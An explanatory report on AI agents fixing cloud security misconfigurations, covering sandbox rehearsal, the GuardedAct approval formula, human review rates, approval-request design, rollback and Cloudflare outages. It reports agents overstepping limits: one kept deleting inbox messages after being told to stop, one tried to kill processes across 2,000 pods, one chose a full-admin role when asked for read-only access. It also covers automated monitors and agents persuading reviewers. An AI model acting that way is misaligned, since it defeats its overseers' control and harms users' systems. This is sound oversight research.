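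Scanners can also accept a value that makes no sense. *Analyzing and Mitigating (with LLMs) the Security Misconfigurations of Helm Charts* (2024), a study of packaged Kubernetes settings, describes a plan to repeat the scans and then review some of the repairs manually. The review was partly meant to rule out memory limits of zero, which could satisfy a rule that only requires a limit to be set.

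A repair can also remove the weakness completely and still be wrong. If the agent deletes the shop's open rule without adding one for the reporting job, the scan still passes, because the scanner doesn't check whether the job can still produce sales summaries. Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't guarantee that a repaired system behaves as it did before.

A better test would therefore check both the connections that must work and those that must fail. For the shop, the web server and the reporting job must be able to reach port 5432, and an outside address must not. Writing these three checks takes a few minutes if somebody knows about the reporting job. The agent can propose them from the connection logs, but the database's owner should confirm them, because an agent that missed the job when drafting the repair would probably leave it out of the test too.

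### Trying the repair in a copy

Terraform's plan is the simplest way to check a repair in advance. It shows that the open rule will disappear, but not whether a program depends on that rule. To find that out, the agent needs a running copy of the environment. Shahriar and colleagues describe a two-phase workflow that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which an agent tries its work in a copy before it touches the real environment. A failed attempt then wastes only some time and computing, so the agent can explore more freely than it would be allowed to in production.

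Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, add a calculation that decides which rehearsed actions may go ahead without a person. Their system, GuardedAct, deals with failures in applications made of many small services. A language model reads a diagnosis and proposes actions from a closed list of five types, such as restarting a service, limiting its traffic or restoring an earlier configuration. GuardedAct simulates each action in a simplified copy and estimates its blast radius:

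B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s | a)

The sum covers the services within three steps of the target on a dependency map. The weight w(s) is service s's share of traffic, from 0 to 1. The term p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulated period for which action a leaves the service degraded, meaning its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

GuardedAct then combines the blast radius with r(a), a score for how easily people can reverse that type of action:

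RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / B_max) · (1 − r(a))

B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for the incident. The result is called rollback confidence. If it is at least equal to a threshold set by the operator (0.6 by default), the action runs automatically. Otherwise a person reviews it.

Suppose restarting the shop's web server would degrade only that server, for half of the simulated period. With a traffic weight of 0.9, the blast radius is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Cai and colleagues give a restart a reversibility score of 0.10. If the worst proposal has a blast radius of 0.9, the rollback confidence is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. A person has to approve the restart at the default threshold, but it would run automatically if the operator lowered the threshold to 0.5.

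Cai and colleagues tested the system on a sample social network, with five kinds of fault and 100 trials of each:

| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Healthy services harmed | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Model limited to the five types of action | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35% |

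The simulation added about eight seconds per action. The closed list alone cut harm from 25.6% to 14.2%, more than half of the total reduction. The rest involved a lot of human work, since GuardedAct referred about a third of its actions to people.

The threshold lets an operator trade speed for caution. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the harm rate from 12% to under 2%, but recovery fell from 94% to 65% and the share of actions sent to a person rose from 5% to 80%. Cai and colleagues recommend a value between 0.55 and 0.70. They also found that removing the gate altogether lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points, which is hard to reconcile with the higher recovery at lower thresholds.

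The formula has a flaw that matters for security. Because B(a) can't exceed B_max, rollback confidence can never fall below the reversibility score. Restoring an earlier configuration has a reversibility score of 0.90, so it always passes the default threshold, however large its blast radius. For the shop, a rollback might bring back the firewall rule that opened the database to the internet. The simulation would show no slow responses or errors, because an exposed database still works. GuardedAct measures reliability, so a team using it for security controls would have to add a test for exposure.

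B_max also makes the score relative to the worst proposal. A restart with 40% of that proposal's blast radius scores 0.64 and runs automatically, whether the worst proposal would slow down one minor service or bring down the whole site.

A copy can differ from production in ways that hide a bad repair. In GuardedAct's copy, stand-ins for the real services replay the last five minutes of measurements and then simulate the next 60 seconds. If an agent rehearsed deleting the shop's open rule at three in the afternoon, the recording would not include the reporting job, and the rehearsal would go well. Cai and colleagues point out that their method also assumes a complete map of dependencies. If the map doesn't connect the job to the database, a longer recording may not help. A wrong diagnosis can also get through, because an action on the wrong service may look harmless in the copy and then run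 automatically.

Even a fuller copy can differ from production. A copy built from the infrastructure files lacks any changes engineers made by hand. If it holds only a small sample of the data, a query that takes an hour in production may finish in seconds. Copying all the real data would remove that difference, but the team would then have a second database of customers' orders to protect. The team can at least run the rare jobs in the copy, including the nightly summary and the year-end snapshot, without waiting for their scheduled times.

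### Repairing the files or the live resource

Chauhan's loop edits source files, while SHIELDS changes the machine itself. A live repair works at once, which matters if someone is already trying passwords against the database. A repair in the files leaves the weakness in place until the next deployment, but colleagues can review it, and it applies to everything the team later builds from those files. If 20 databases share one template, a single edit can repair or break all of them.

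The main weakness of a live repair is that the next deployment can undo it. Suppose that on Monday an agent deletes the shop's open rule and adds a proper one for the reporting job, both directly in AWS. The scanner checks the live database, finds nothing and closes the finding. The Terraform file still contains the open rule. On Thursday a developer gives the web server more memory and runs Terraform, which compares the file with the live environment and plans to put back what is missing:

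```
~ aws_instance.web
    instance_type = "t3.small" -> "t3.medium"

+ aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule.db_open
    cidr_ipv4 = "0.0.0.0/0"
    from_port = 5432
    to_port   = 5432

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

The developer expected the change to the web server and may not look closely at the other entry. The deployment then reopens the database. The agent's new rule for the reporting job probably remains, because Terraform generally doesn't change separate rules it didn't create. Orders and sales summaries continue, so nobody has a reason to notice until the next live scan.

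An agent can avoid this by checking the files and the live resource separately:

| Open rule in the files? | Database open in reality? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Repair the files, and the live database too if the danger is urgent |
| No | Yes | Deploy the repaired files, or find out what else is opening the port |
| Yes | No | Repair the files before anyone deploys them |
| No | No | Close the finding |

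A live repair on Monday afternoon leaves the shop in the state shown in the third row. The agent should therefore open a pull request for the files as soon as it makes an urgent live repair, and keep the finding open until someone accepts the request and deploys the result. Some resources have no files because an engineer created them by hand. For these, a live repair is the only option, and it can last until someone changes the resource again.

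SHIELDS partly connects the two approaches. When it finishes, it collects the successful repairs in a playbook for Ansible, a tool that applies scripted settings to machines. A team could review the playbook and run it on every new machine, so that a replacement server doesn't start with the old weaknesses. But Hamara and colleagues scored only the repairs that the agents made on the original machines. A command that worked there may have relied on something an earlier, failed attempt left behind, so the team should run the playbook on a fresh machine and scan that machine before trusting the playbook.

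## Human approval of proposed changes

The agent's repair for the shop's open database port has passed its tests, but the database's owner, who has to approve it, is in a meeting for the next two hours. If the agent waits, anyone on the internet can keep trying passwords against the database during that time. If it goes ahead, any mistake the tests missed will reach production unreviewed. Waiting makes sense only if the owner has a reasonable chance of noticing such a mistake, and recent measurements suggest that reviewers often miss them.

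### Three forms of approval

The owner can approve each change, approve a class of changes in advance, or supervise the agent as it works and stop it if necessary.

| Form | Example | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each change | The owner accepts or rejects this repair | A mistake that shows in the request, or one that only the owner would recognise | Anything the request leaves out |
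| Approval of a class in advance | The agent may close port 5432 on test databases at any time | Every change outside the class, at any hour | A bad change inside the class |
| Supervision with power to stop | An engineer watches the agent and can halt it | Trouble that shows while the work is going on | A change that finishes before the engineer reacts |

A class of permitted changes needs careful boundaries. Permission to close any port that is open to the internet would let the agent close port 443 on the web server, which would take the shop offline. A safer class might cover only port 5432 on test databases, with at most five changes an hour. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an order for applying such rules. Software first blocks any change that a deny rule covers, as AWS does with access policies, then allows any change that an allow rule covers,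 and sends the rest to a person.

But people may be reluctant to decide in advance. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged every action blocked 59.6% of these actions. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, and blocked only about 40%.

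Most of that group put off deciding until the agent asked. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. Their "allow" and "never" rules did better, blocking 31 of the 46 overreaching actions they covered, although the people who chose "never" may simply have been more cautious. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might welcome $12 travel insurance that she forgot to request.

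Experienced users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve individual actions less often than newer users but interrupt the agent more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring. But users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how many dangerous actions people stopped.

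Supervisors also need a reliable way to stop the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Even when supervisors can stop the agent, some errors give no sign that anything is wrong. They would notice if the agent took an online shop offline, because orders would stop and alarms would go off, but they might not notice if it opened the shop's database to the internet, because everything would keep working.

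Some products have the user approve a plan rather than each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent whose user approves a plan and later the finished pull request. For the database repair, the user would make two decisions instead of approving every log search and edit separately.

### Do attackers outrun reviewers?

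The 22-second figure that Google's Francis deSouza quoted at the company's conference, as ITPro reported, comes from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then hand their access to a second group, which might encrypt the victim's files for ransom. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median time from break-in to hand-off was more than eight hours in 2022. By 2025, the first group was increasingly installing the second group's malware during the break-in itself, and the median had fallen to 22 seconds.

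That is a real change, but the 22-second figure measures the time until the second group has access, which may be well before that group does any damage. Such hand-offs also appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Vendors less often quote another figure from Kutscher's report, the median time attackers spent in a network before discovery, which rose from 11 days to 14. An hour's wait for approval adds only 0.3% to 14 days. Mandiant (2026) bases its figures on its own investigations of targeted attacks, so neither number describes the average company.

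CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, measures how long criminals take to get from the first machine they reach to others. In 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls the average a 65% increase in speed from the year before, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. A third company, Sysdig, claims that attacks now unfold in under eight minutes, but Help Net Security's *Sysdig delivers cloud security that runs inside AI coding agents* gives no method for the figure and doesn't define when an attack begins or ends.

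All of these companies sell defences, so they have an interest in publishing alarming figures. Still, CrowdStrike's average is a good reason to let an agent cut off a machine where an intruder is already active. If a reviewer takes two hours to respond, the intruder will probably have moved to other machines by then. The average is a much weaker reason to skip approval for fixing ordinary misconfigurations. The suppliers in Verizon's data took months to fix many of theirs, so a two-hour wait for approval would have made little difference.

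Speed does not always help with software flaws either. Kutscher estimates that attackers exploited vulnerabilities an average of seven days before a patch came out, so even an agent that installed every patch instantly would, on average, have been too late.

Agents can also make wrong changes quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which the company's own agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Chauhan's repair loop took 15 seconds per file with its best model, and at that rate an agent could edit 240 files an hour. If it misunderstood one rule, it could repeat the mistake in every file while the owner was away.

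### When approval is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a change is wrong, H the harm it would then do, and r the share of that harm that rollback removes. Without approval, the expected harm is p × H × (1 − r). A reviewer who catches a share c of wrong changes prevents that share of the harm. In return, the organisation pays for the reviewer's time, w, and for the wait of t hours, each of which has an expected loss of L. Approval is therefore worth its cost when

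p × c × H × (1 − r) > L × t + w

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the rule. For the open port, L is based on an assumed 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of a break-in costing $500,000.

| | Close the shop's open port | Isolate a machine where malware is encrypting files | Delete an old backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance the change is wrong | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| c, share of wrong changes caught | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
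| H, harm from a wrong change | $20,000 | $2,000 | $500,000 |
| r, share of harm rollback removes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| L, expected loss per hour of delay | $50 | $50,000 | $1 |
| t, wait in hours | 2 | 0.25 | 24 |
| w, cost of the reviewer's time | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Benefit of approval | $400 | $40 | $5,000 |
| Cost of approval | $125 | $12,525 | $49 |
| Better choice | Wait for approval | Act at once | Wait for approval |

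The case for requiring human approval is strong for the deletion because nobody can undo it, even though it is the least likely of the three changes to be wrong. The isolation is the most likely to be wrong, but a false alarm takes only one machine offline for a while.

For the open port, it is worth waiting up to 7.5 hours for approval. If the owner were away until the next morning, then under the rule it would be better to let the agent act than to wait, and better still to ask a deputy who could answer within an hour.

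The rule leaves out some costs, such as the cost of refusing good changes. Suppose the owner wrongly refuses 14% of them, and each refusal leaves the port open for another day at a cost of $1,200. That adds about $151 (0.9 × 0.14 × $1,200) to the cost of approval, for a total of $276, which is still below the benefit of $400. The value of r also depends on the kind of mistake, since rollback can restore a lost connection but can't retrieve customer data that an intruder has copied. Where a law or contract requires a person to approve a change, that requirement applies regardless of the calculation.

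### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Teams are probably more likely to overestimate c than any other number in the rule. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it, lowers c. So does approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many requests.

Anthropic says that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93%. Neither figure measures c, because most of the requests may have been harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. They may read plans more carefully than permission prompts, but they may also reject a safe plan because they want something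 else.

Measuring c requires planting mistakes. For a study Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 refused it, so c was 13.6%. It was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

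Anthropic had a stake in this result because it was about to replace manual approval with an automated reviewer, called auto mode, as the default. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, and the owner of a real database would probably check commands more carefully. On the other hand, a wrong firewall rule can look reasonable, so it may be harder to catch than the planted commands, which were obviously dangerous.

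Other studies found higher values of c under easier conditions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each. The volunteers caught between 45% and 76% of the unsafe ones, depending on how much information the requests included. But half the requests were unsafe, and people find more mistakes when they expect them. Yan's 59.6% also comes from a test with a high share of overreaching actions, seven out of 18.

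Developers who distrust AI-written code don't always check it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. In the survey, 96% of developers said they don't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always check it before committing it. Amazon has made peer review mandatory for access to production.

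The choice of c can change the decision for the open port. With all the other numbers as before, the longest wait that approval is worth shrinks like this:

| c | Where the value comes from | Benefit of approval | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Invented for the example | $400 | 7 hours 30 minutes |
| 17% | Anthropic's testers early in a session | $136 | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | $109 | 1 hour 41 minutes |
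| 5% | The same testers after 50 or more prompts | $40 | 18 minutes |

If the owner catches mistakes only as often as the average tester did, waiting until four o'clock isn't worth it.

Approval is still worth keeping, because the team can also raise c by asking for it less often. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a day and four of them are wrong. A tired reviewer who sees all 200 and catches 5% of the mistakes finds one in a five-day week. If the team approves 170 routine changes in advance, and one of the four wrong changes is among them, a reviewer who catches 17% of the mistakes in the remaining 30 finds two or three a week. One wrong change a day now gets no review, so the routine class should contain only changes that do little harm when they go wrong.

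Yan's results are a reason not to expect too much from having a model choose which actions the user reviews. In a third group, a model approved eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. These participants answered fewer requests than those who judged all 18, but they blocked slightly less of the overreach, 53.9%. The sessions were short, so perhaps neither group had time to get tired.

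Software can also review proposed changes. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. It let 116 through, of which the testers caught only six, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. In one real case, someone at Anthropic asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch. But an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and changes to firewall rules and access policies often fall into that category.

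A team can measure its own c, the share of mistakes its reviewers catch, by adding known mistakes to the review queue, provided that approving one never runs anything, as in Anthropic's study. If reviewers catch 24 of 40, the true rate is probably between 45% and 75%, which is imprecise but much better than a guess.

### What an approval request should contain

Reviewers can't catch a mistake the approval request doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misbehaving and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (a few reports had both problems). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

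Hossain and colleagues tested how much better requests help. They divided their 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests caught | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
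| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Only 20 people used each of the last two versions, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Reviewers also refused more safe requests as they learned more, so part of the gain may come from general caution.

For the shop's database, a good request might look like this:

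| Part | What the owner reads |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Close the finding that port 5432 accepts connections from every address |
| Exact change | Add TCP 5432 from the reporting job's group. Delete TCP 5432 from 0.0.0.0/0 |
| Access gained | None |
| Access lost | Every address except the web server and the reporting job |
| Evidence | Only those two clients connected in the last 30 days (link to the log query) |
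| Uncertainty | A job that runs once a quarter might not appear in the logs |
| Alternatives | Add the new rule today and delete the old one after tonight's sales summary |
| Rollback plan | Add a narrow rule for any client that fails, because restoring the old rule would reopen the database |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today, or sooner if the files or the live rules change |

The owner is most likely to have something to add about the uncertainty row, since she may remember that the accountants run a quarterly job. She should be able to reply with a comment as well as a yes or no, so that she can, for example, ask the agent to wait until the accountants have finished on Friday. The rollback row shows whether she can recover from the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends.

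Ordinary software should fill in the rows on access gained and lost by comparing the old and new configurations, because if the agent has misunderstood its own change, it will describe the change it meant to make. The system that Hossain and colleagues built uses a recorder that logs the agent's actions, and ignores the agent's own account. Anthropic likewise hides the agent's messages from auto mode so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. For an access policy or a long rule list, one example of a packet or request that would be treated differently may help more than the full comparison.

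Some mistakes show up only when the reviewer looks at several changes together. For example, one reviewer might let the guest network reach a test server on Monday, and another might let the test server reach the database on Wednesday. Each request looks reasonable, but together they let an intruder on the guest network who takes over the test server reach the customers' orders. A request should therefore describe what will be possible once the change is combined with the existing configuration. Even this may not be enough, because when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the plain log or the rearranged version. A diagram of the path might work better.

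### Applying exactly what the owner approved

An owner approves one particular change, but the team may release a different one. The agent might rewrite the file after the owner has read it, perhaps to fix a formatting error. A colleague might merge a second edit into the same Terraform files before deployment, so that the deployment applies both. Or the files might stay the same while an address group named in them gains a new member. In each case, the records show that the owner approved the change, although she never saw what the team released.

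Software can prevent most of this with a fingerprint, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters even one character:

1. Terraform works out its plan and saves it to a file.
2. Software builds the approval request from that file and computes its fingerprint.
3. The owner's approval records the fingerprint and an expiry time.
4. Just before release, the deployment software computes the fingerprint again and checks that the live rules haven't changed since the request. If anything differs, it stops, and the agent has to ask again.

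Terraform can apply a saved plan without altering it, and rejects the plan if its record of the environment has changed since the plan was saved. That record may not include manual edits, so the last step also checks the live rules. The deployment software has to run these checks, because an agent that could skip them could also deploy a change other than the approved one.

An agent can also stretch an approval to cover something the person never considered. This caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined in auto mode, where the automated reviewer usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had already agreed to it. In one example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, and the reviewer took this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. With a fingerprint, the deployment software doesn't have to interpret what the owner meant. If she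 approves deleting one firewall rule, a similar deletion later has a different fingerprint and needs its own approval, unless she has deliberately approved the whole class.

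## Gradual release and rollback

The owner has approved the repair to the shop's database, and the deployment software has checked that nothing has changed since she read it. The repair could still be wrong, because reviewers miss mistakes and testing in a copy of the system can miss a job that rarely runs. Releasing the change gradually limits the harm from such a mistake. Rollback can undo some of that harm but seldom all of it, and rolling back a security control can cause new harm.

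### Saved state, compensating actions and timers

In the simplest form of rollback, software copies the rules before a change and restores the copy if something breaks. The team doesn't have to understand what went wrong, but it loses every change made since the copy. Suppose software saves the shop's rules at nine, the agent closes port 5432 at ten, and a colleague adds a rule for a new payment provider at eleven. If the team restores the nine o'clock rules at noon, the reporting job can connect again but payments stop.

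A compensating action offsets one change and leaves the others alone. The saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987, extends this to a series of steps. Each step has its own compensating action, and if a step fails, software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. An agent might move the shop's database to a new security group like this:

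| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a group with rules for the web server and the reporting job | Delete the new group |
| 2 | Attach the new group to the database | Detach the new group |
| 3 | Detach the old group, which contains the open rule | Attach the old group again |

If the team has to roll back after step 3, it should attach the old group before detaching the new one, because the reverse order would briefly cut off the web server. The new group has to be detached before it can be deleted, because AWS won't delete a group that is still in use.

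*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) uses sagas to repair running services and points out that each action takes effect immediately, before the saga has finished. Between steps 2 and 3, the database accepts any traffic that either group permits, so it is still open to the internet. If a compensating action fails, Bindschaedler's software logs the failure and alerts a person, because undoing a failed undo soon becomes hard to follow.

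Both methods need a working connection to the system that changed, but timed confirmation doesn't. The device saves its current configuration, applies the new one and starts a timer. If no confirmation arrives before the timer runs out, the device restores the saved configuration by itself. On Juniper's routers and firewalls, the command is `commit confirmed`.

### An agent that locks itself out

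Suppose the shop runs in its own data centre again, behind an ordered list of rules that checks every packet separately. An agent on the machine 10.1.4.10 manages the firewall through port 22 at the address 10.1.0.1. The security team asks it to block every other internal machine from that port, and the agent adds two rules at the top:

| Position | Action | Source | Destination | Port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
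| 5 | Deny | Any internal address | 10.1.0.1 (firewall) | 22 |
| 6 | Permit | 10.1.4.10 (agent) | 10.1.0.1 (firewall) | 22 |

Both lines are valid, but they are in the wrong order. The deny at position 5 matches the agent's own packets first, so the permit below it has no effect. With a five-minute timer, the result would be:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The agent sends the change and asks for a five-minute timer |
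| 14:00:05 | The firewall applies the new list, and the agent's connection goes dead |
| 14:00:35 | The agent tries to reconnect, and the firewall drops its packets |
| 14:05:05 | The timer runs out, and the firewall restores the old list |
| 14:05:15 | The agent reconnects and finds that its change has gone |

Even with a saved copy of the rules and a perfect list of compensating actions, the agent could not have sent either to the firewall. Without the timer, an engineer would have had to use a separate management line or drive to the data centre.

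The agent should confirm the change through a new connection, because a stateful firewall may keep an existing connection alive while it blocks every new one. It should also test the connections that other systems need, such as the web server's connection to the database. If one of these is broken and the agent confirms the change anyway, it cancels the automatic rollback that would have ended the outage.

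A timer works well for mistakes that show up within minutes. It would have to run overnight to cover the 2 a.m. sales summary, and a lock-out would then last just as long. The team can use a short timer against lock-outs and check the summary separately the next morning.

An agent can usually correct a bad AWS security group rule, because its commands go to AWS rather than through the group. But if the agent adds an explicit deny to an access policy and the deny covers its own role, AWS will refuse its command to remove it. A scheduled program with a separate role could restore the old policy, as long as the new deny doesn't cover that role too.

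### What a rollback can't bring back

Bindschaedler sorts actions into four classes by what software can do when they fail. A restartable action is safe to run again. A reversible action has an exact inverse that software can apply automatically. A compensatable action needs a specific repair step supplied with it. An irreversible action cannot be undone, and Bindschaedler's software blocks it unless a person authorises it separately.

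Security changes fit these classes roughly as follows:

| Change | Class | Way back | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the same settings again | Restartable | Run it again | Nothing |
| Add a deny rule | Reversible | Delete the rule | Orders lost while it was there |
| Add a permit rule | Reversible | Delete the rule | Copies of any data that outsiders took |
| Replace the database password | Compensatable | Issue another and give it to every program that needs it | Failed logins in the meantime |
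| Restore an earlier configuration | Compensatable | Apply the later one again | Any harm from weaknesses that came back |
| Delete a database that has no backup | Irreversible | None | The loss |

The classes describe the setting rather than its consequences, and Bindschaedler warns that a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it. If the agent wrongly blocks the web server for 20 minutes, the shop loses orders during that time, but customers can come back later. If it wrongly opens the database for 20 minutes, an intruder who gets in has time to copy it, since copying 2 gigabytes at 100 megabits per second takes 160 seconds. Deleting the permit afterwards restores the rules exactly, but the intruder still has the copied order data.

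Reversing a repair brings the weakness back. If a failed 2 a.m. summary triggers an automatic rollback, the shop's database is open to the internet for the rest of the night. A missing report is a smaller problem, so a failed summary should only trigger an alert. If the web server loses access, the team may want an immediate response, but software can restore that access with a narrow rule, as in the rollback plan the owner approved, without undoing the repair.

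Timed confirmation has the same problem. If an agent closes the port and crashes before confirming, the timer reopens the port. For a repair, the timer should therefore restore a configuration that the team would accept overnight, with any known clients permitted and the rest of the internet blocked.

### Releasing a change in stages

A gradual release is meant to catch mistakes while they affect few customers. Suppose a larger version of the shop takes 100 orders a minute through 20 web servers. A new rule breaks every order it touches, and the team needs three minutes to notice and stop it. The shop loses 300 orders if the rule goes to all 20 servers at once, but only 15 if it goes to one server first.

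Rare failures are harder to catch this way. If the rule affects only one order in 1,000, the first server will receive such an order about once every 200 minutes, so there is only about a 5% chance that one will arrive during a ten-minute wait before the next stage. A longer first stage or a test order designed to trigger the suspected problem would help.

A rule that wrongly allows traffic is worse than one that wrongly blocks it, because an exposed database keeps working, so health metrics stay normal and the release continues. Starting with a few servers may not limit the damage. If 20 database servers each hold a full copy of the orders, opening one exposes as much data as opening all 20. The team should therefore test at the first stage that outside connections fail, if possible before the rule can expose real data.

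Releasing a change in stages also takes time, which is a problem when attackers are already exploiting the weakness it fixes. A team can shorten the waits between stages for an urgent repair, but if it skips them, the change reaches every system before it has been tested in real use.

### Three outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the company had three outages that began with automated or urgent configuration changes. An agent that changes security settings can fail in the same ways, though no language-model agent caused these outages. Cloudflare has described the failures in unusual detail.

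| | 18 November 2025 | 5 December 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | New database permissions led software to generate an oversized file | Engineers switched off a testing tool during an urgent security fix | A cleanup job deleted customers' address records |
| Spread | The file went to every machine | The setting reached the whole network in seconds | The job deleted records for 50 minutes |
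| Way back | An earlier copy of the file | The earlier setting | Several different repairs |
| Time to full recovery | 5 hours 38 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 hours 7 minutes |

The November file listed the traits that a machine-learning model uses to recognise bots, and software regenerated it every five minutes by querying a database. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were gradually changing permissions on that database. Whenever the query ran on an updated part, it returned duplicate entries, and the software that read the resulting file failed because the file exceeded one of its limits.

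Changing the database gradually gave little protection, because each new file went to the entire network. It also made the fault harder to find, because good and bad files alternated at first and the network kept recovering and failing again. This pattern, along with a coincidental outage of Cloudflare's separately hosted status page, led engineers to suspect an attack.

Customers had been seeing errors since 11:28, but Cloudflare's engineers restored the old file quickly once they knew the cause. By 14:24 they had stopped new files and confirmed that an old one worked, and by 14:30 the old one was in place across the network. A system can still need repair after its old settings are restored. A backlog of login attempts slowed Cloudflare's control panel until about 15:30, and engineers were restarting other services until 17:06.

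Cloudflare's December outage began with an effort to protect its customers from a serious, newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers gradually released a change to inspect larger web requests. But an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger requests, so they switched it off through a system that sends settings across its network within seconds. This triggered an old bug and caused errors for customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

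The engineers had used an emergency switch that had worked before, but never on this type of rule. Automated alerts led them to declare an incident three minutes after the change. They reversed it at 09:11, 24 minutes after the change, and all traffic was back a minute later. The reversal worked so well because the change had deleted nothing. People spent most of the outage finding the cause and acting on it, so a release system that detected errors and reversed the change automatically could have shortened the outage.

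### Why reverting the February change was not enough

Some Cloudflare customers bring their own internet addresses, in blocks called prefixes. Cloudflare advertises each prefix by telling other networks to send it the traffic for those addresses. If it withdraws a prefix, visitors can't reach the customer's site. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new cleanup job meant to remove only the prefixes that customers had asked Cloudflare to delete.

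The job requested a list of prefixes with the filter `pending_delete`, but gave the filter no value. The server treated the empty value as no filter and returned every prefix. The job then began deleting them all, along with related records such as service bindings, which connect a prefix to the Cloudflare products that handle its traffic.

The job removed about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes from the network before an engineer stopped it. At an average of 22 a minute, removing them all would have taken more than three hours. The slow pace limited the damage, but this was hardly a gradual release, because the job's progress did not depend on any health measurement. A limit of 50 deletions without human review would have stopped it after just over two minutes.

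Stopping the job prevented further deletions, but did nothing to recreate what it had already deleted. Cloudflare (2026) describes three groups of customers:

| What the job had removed | What restored service |
|---|---|
| The advertisement only | The customer switched it on again in the control panel |
| The advertisement and some bindings | The customer could restore some prefixes but not others |
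| The advertisement and all bindings | Engineers had to restore the bindings and send them to every machine on the network's edge |

About 800 prefixes were back by around 20:20. The other 300 or so had lost their bindings, so the control panel had nothing to switch on. Engineers finished restoring them at 23:03. (Cloudflare gives the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, an hour less.)

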